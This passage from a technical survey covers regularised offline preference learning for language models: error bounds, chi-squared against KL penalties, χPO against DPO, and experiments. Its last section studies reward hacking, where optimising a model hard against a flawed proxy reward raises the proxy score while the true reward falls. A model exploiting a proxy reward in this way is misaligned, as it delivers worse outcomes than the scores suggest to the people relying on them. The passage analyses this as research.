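The exponential factor is a worst case. In the two-answer example, no weight can exceed 10, however large η is. Wu and colleagues' experiments do not test this factor, because they used η = 1 and collected new data during learning. In those experiments, the greedy method did about as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

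### What happens as regularisation weakens

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out the error for every η when there are |S| prompts and |A| possible responses. Their algorithm lowers each average reward by a count-based penalty, as the LCB rule does, then applies the closed-form solution. Up to constants and logarithms, its error is

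err(n, η) = the smaller of η|S||A|C/n and √(|S||A|C/n),

where C is the largest importance weight of π*. They also prove that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems, again up to logarithms. The fast rate holds until η reaches √(n/(|S||A|C)). Beyond that point the penalty is too weak to help, and the error is the same as without regularisation.

| Source | What the data must cover | Bound on the gap in J_η |
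|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Every response | Order η/n |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | The regularised optimum | Order η/n |
| Wu and colleagues | The reference policy | Order ηe^(2η)/n |
| Ji and colleagues | The regularised optimum | Order η/n, then 1/√n when η is large |

Suppose there are 20 prompts with two answers each, and π_ref gives the rarer answer 10% of the time. Then C is at most 10 and |S||A|C is at most 400. Every policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so regularisation adds at most 2.3/η to the loss relative to the best policy. The next table sets constants and logarithms to 1.

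| η | err, 10,000 records | err, 1 million records | err, 100 million records | Maximum cost of regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0046 |

The comparison with π_ref depends only on err, which strong regularisation makes small, but the comparison with the best policy also depends on the last column. With a million records, the total is 0.234 at η = 10 and about 0.025 at η = 500, where the slow rate already applies. The fast rate therefore helps a user who wants to stay near the reference policy much more than one who wants the highest reward.

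*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves similar results for the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). The slow rate also applies here when regularisation is weak.

Identifying the best response can be much easier than learning the whole regularised policy. Kang proves that the expected loss from always giving the response with the highest estimated reward shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that, under every candidate reward function, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This assumption is strong for language models, which can often phrase the same answer in several equally good ways.

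### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Suppose a policy always gives an answer that π_ref gives with probability p. Its KL divergence from π_ref is ln(1/p), and its chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1. For a one-in-a-million answer, these are 13.8 and 999,999. The number of records of that answer is proportional to p, so as p falls, the KL penalty grows far more slowly than the uncertainty.

Two calculations, which are not theorems from the papers, show how this affects the comparison with π_ref. Let e = r̂ − r be the error in the estimated reward for a single prompt, with mean ē and variance σ² over π_ref's responses. As in the proof for CQL, the learned policy's estimated gain over π_ref is at least the penalty. Its true gain can be smaller, because it equals the estimated gain minus the difference E_π̂[e] − ē.

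With a KL penalty, the inequality behind the PAC-Bayes bounds limits this difference, and the loss relative to π_ref is at most

(1/η) ln( mean of e^(η(e − ē)) over π_ref's responses ).

(In the exponent, e in brackets is the reward error.) With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference to σ√χ². The loss is then at most the largest possible value of σ√χ² − (β/2)χ², which is

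σ²/(2β).

A rare response with an inflated reward has little effect on the variance, but it can dominate the exponential mean when η is large. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that the harm from training on an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

The chi-squared bound contains no coverage coefficient, and σ² typically shrinks as 1/n. Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, under chi-squared regularisation, the error in the regularised objective is of order η/n without any coverage condition. In their simulations, changing the behaviour policy shifted the error under KL regularisation but made little difference under chi-squared regularisation once the sample was large. Because the penalty keeps the learner close to π_ref, neither bound implies that it can find the best policy without coverage.

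### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* turns this argument into a practical method, χPO, which modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Both methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

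The closed-form optimum lets DPO avoid a separate reward model. If β = 1/η and w is a response's importance weight, the formula for π* implies that r equals β ln w plus a constant. This constant cancels when comparing two responses, so DPO can fit the policy's probabilities directly to the preferences. χPO replaces β ln w with β(w + ln w), which corresponds to a penalty of β(χ²/2 + KL). If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal weights are at most about 1 + R/β under this penalty and e^(R/β) under KL alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 21 under the χPO penalty and 485 million under KL alone.

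The main theorem assumes that the policy class contains the regularised optimum and that the rewards implied by any two responses differ by at most V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants, every comparator π satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E√C(π) + βC(π) + E²/β,

where C(π) = 1 + χ²(π, π_ref) and E = V e^(2R) √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n), with |Π| the number of candidate policies.

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. The best β for a given comparator is E/√C(π), which makes the loss of order E√C(π). Users do not know C(π), but β = E gives a loss of order E·C(π) for all comparators at once. For π_ref, C = 1 and the loss is of order 1/√n. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people nearly always prefer a much better response, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

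An example in the paper has four possible answers. Half of the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n). The remaining answer is worth 0. With n comparisons, there is a substantial chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner may then assign a value of 1 to the wrong one. The following table shows the true returns in that case for n = 1,000, calculated from the two closed-form solutions. The reference policy's return is 0.25.

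| β | KL penalty | χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The KL penalty fails abruptly, while χPO beats the reference policy at every β in the table. With β = 1/ln n, about 0.14, the KL-regularised policy falls short of the safe answer by only about 1/√n, so the paper overstates the case when it says that no β lets DPO do comparably well in this example. The paper refers to a more elaborate example in its appendix in which every β fails.

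The experiments fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

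At DPO's standard setting (β = 0.05 and one pass), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise of three training runs. A poor choice of β or too much training harms χPO much less than DPO. This is partly because χPO's penalty is stronger, which keeps it closer to π_ref at the same β. Comparing the two at equal distance from π_ref would show more clearly whether the chi-squared penalty directs the policy to better responses.

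### True reward and estimated reward

In language-model training, the estimated reward usually comes from a model trained on comparisons. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a small example where this proxy overrates some rare, bad outputs. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. As the KL penalty weakens, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at η = 20, still above the starting policy. When the best of N responses is chosen by proxy reward (best-of-N selection), the true reward peaks at 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, well below the starting policy.

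*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation against a proxy strengthens. Once the true reward starts to fall, optimising harder will not raise it again. The effect of optimisation also depends on where the proxy is wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that a proxy that misranks the best responses looks acceptable at small KL divergences, but the win rate collapses at larger ones.

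Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much reward a policy can gain from a given amount of data. Their theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence K from π_ref can then gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. The best of 2M normally distributed rewards exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 ln(2M)). The gain therefore grows as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M, so the useful KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

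To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the "true" reward. It labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N selection, the formulas explained these shares of the variation in peak true reward:

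| Growth with the number of comparisons M | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The data clearly favour logarithmic growth but barely distinguish ln M from √(ln M) for this proxy. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. Reweighting the responses by the KL-regularised formula gave nearly the same results as best-of-N selection. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%.

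This slow growth is consistent with the 1/n rates, which describe how quickly the learner approaches a fixed optimum. In this model, each new comparison can reveal a better response than any seen before. The measured peaks are more favourable than a developer could expect, because Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to decide where to stop optimising.
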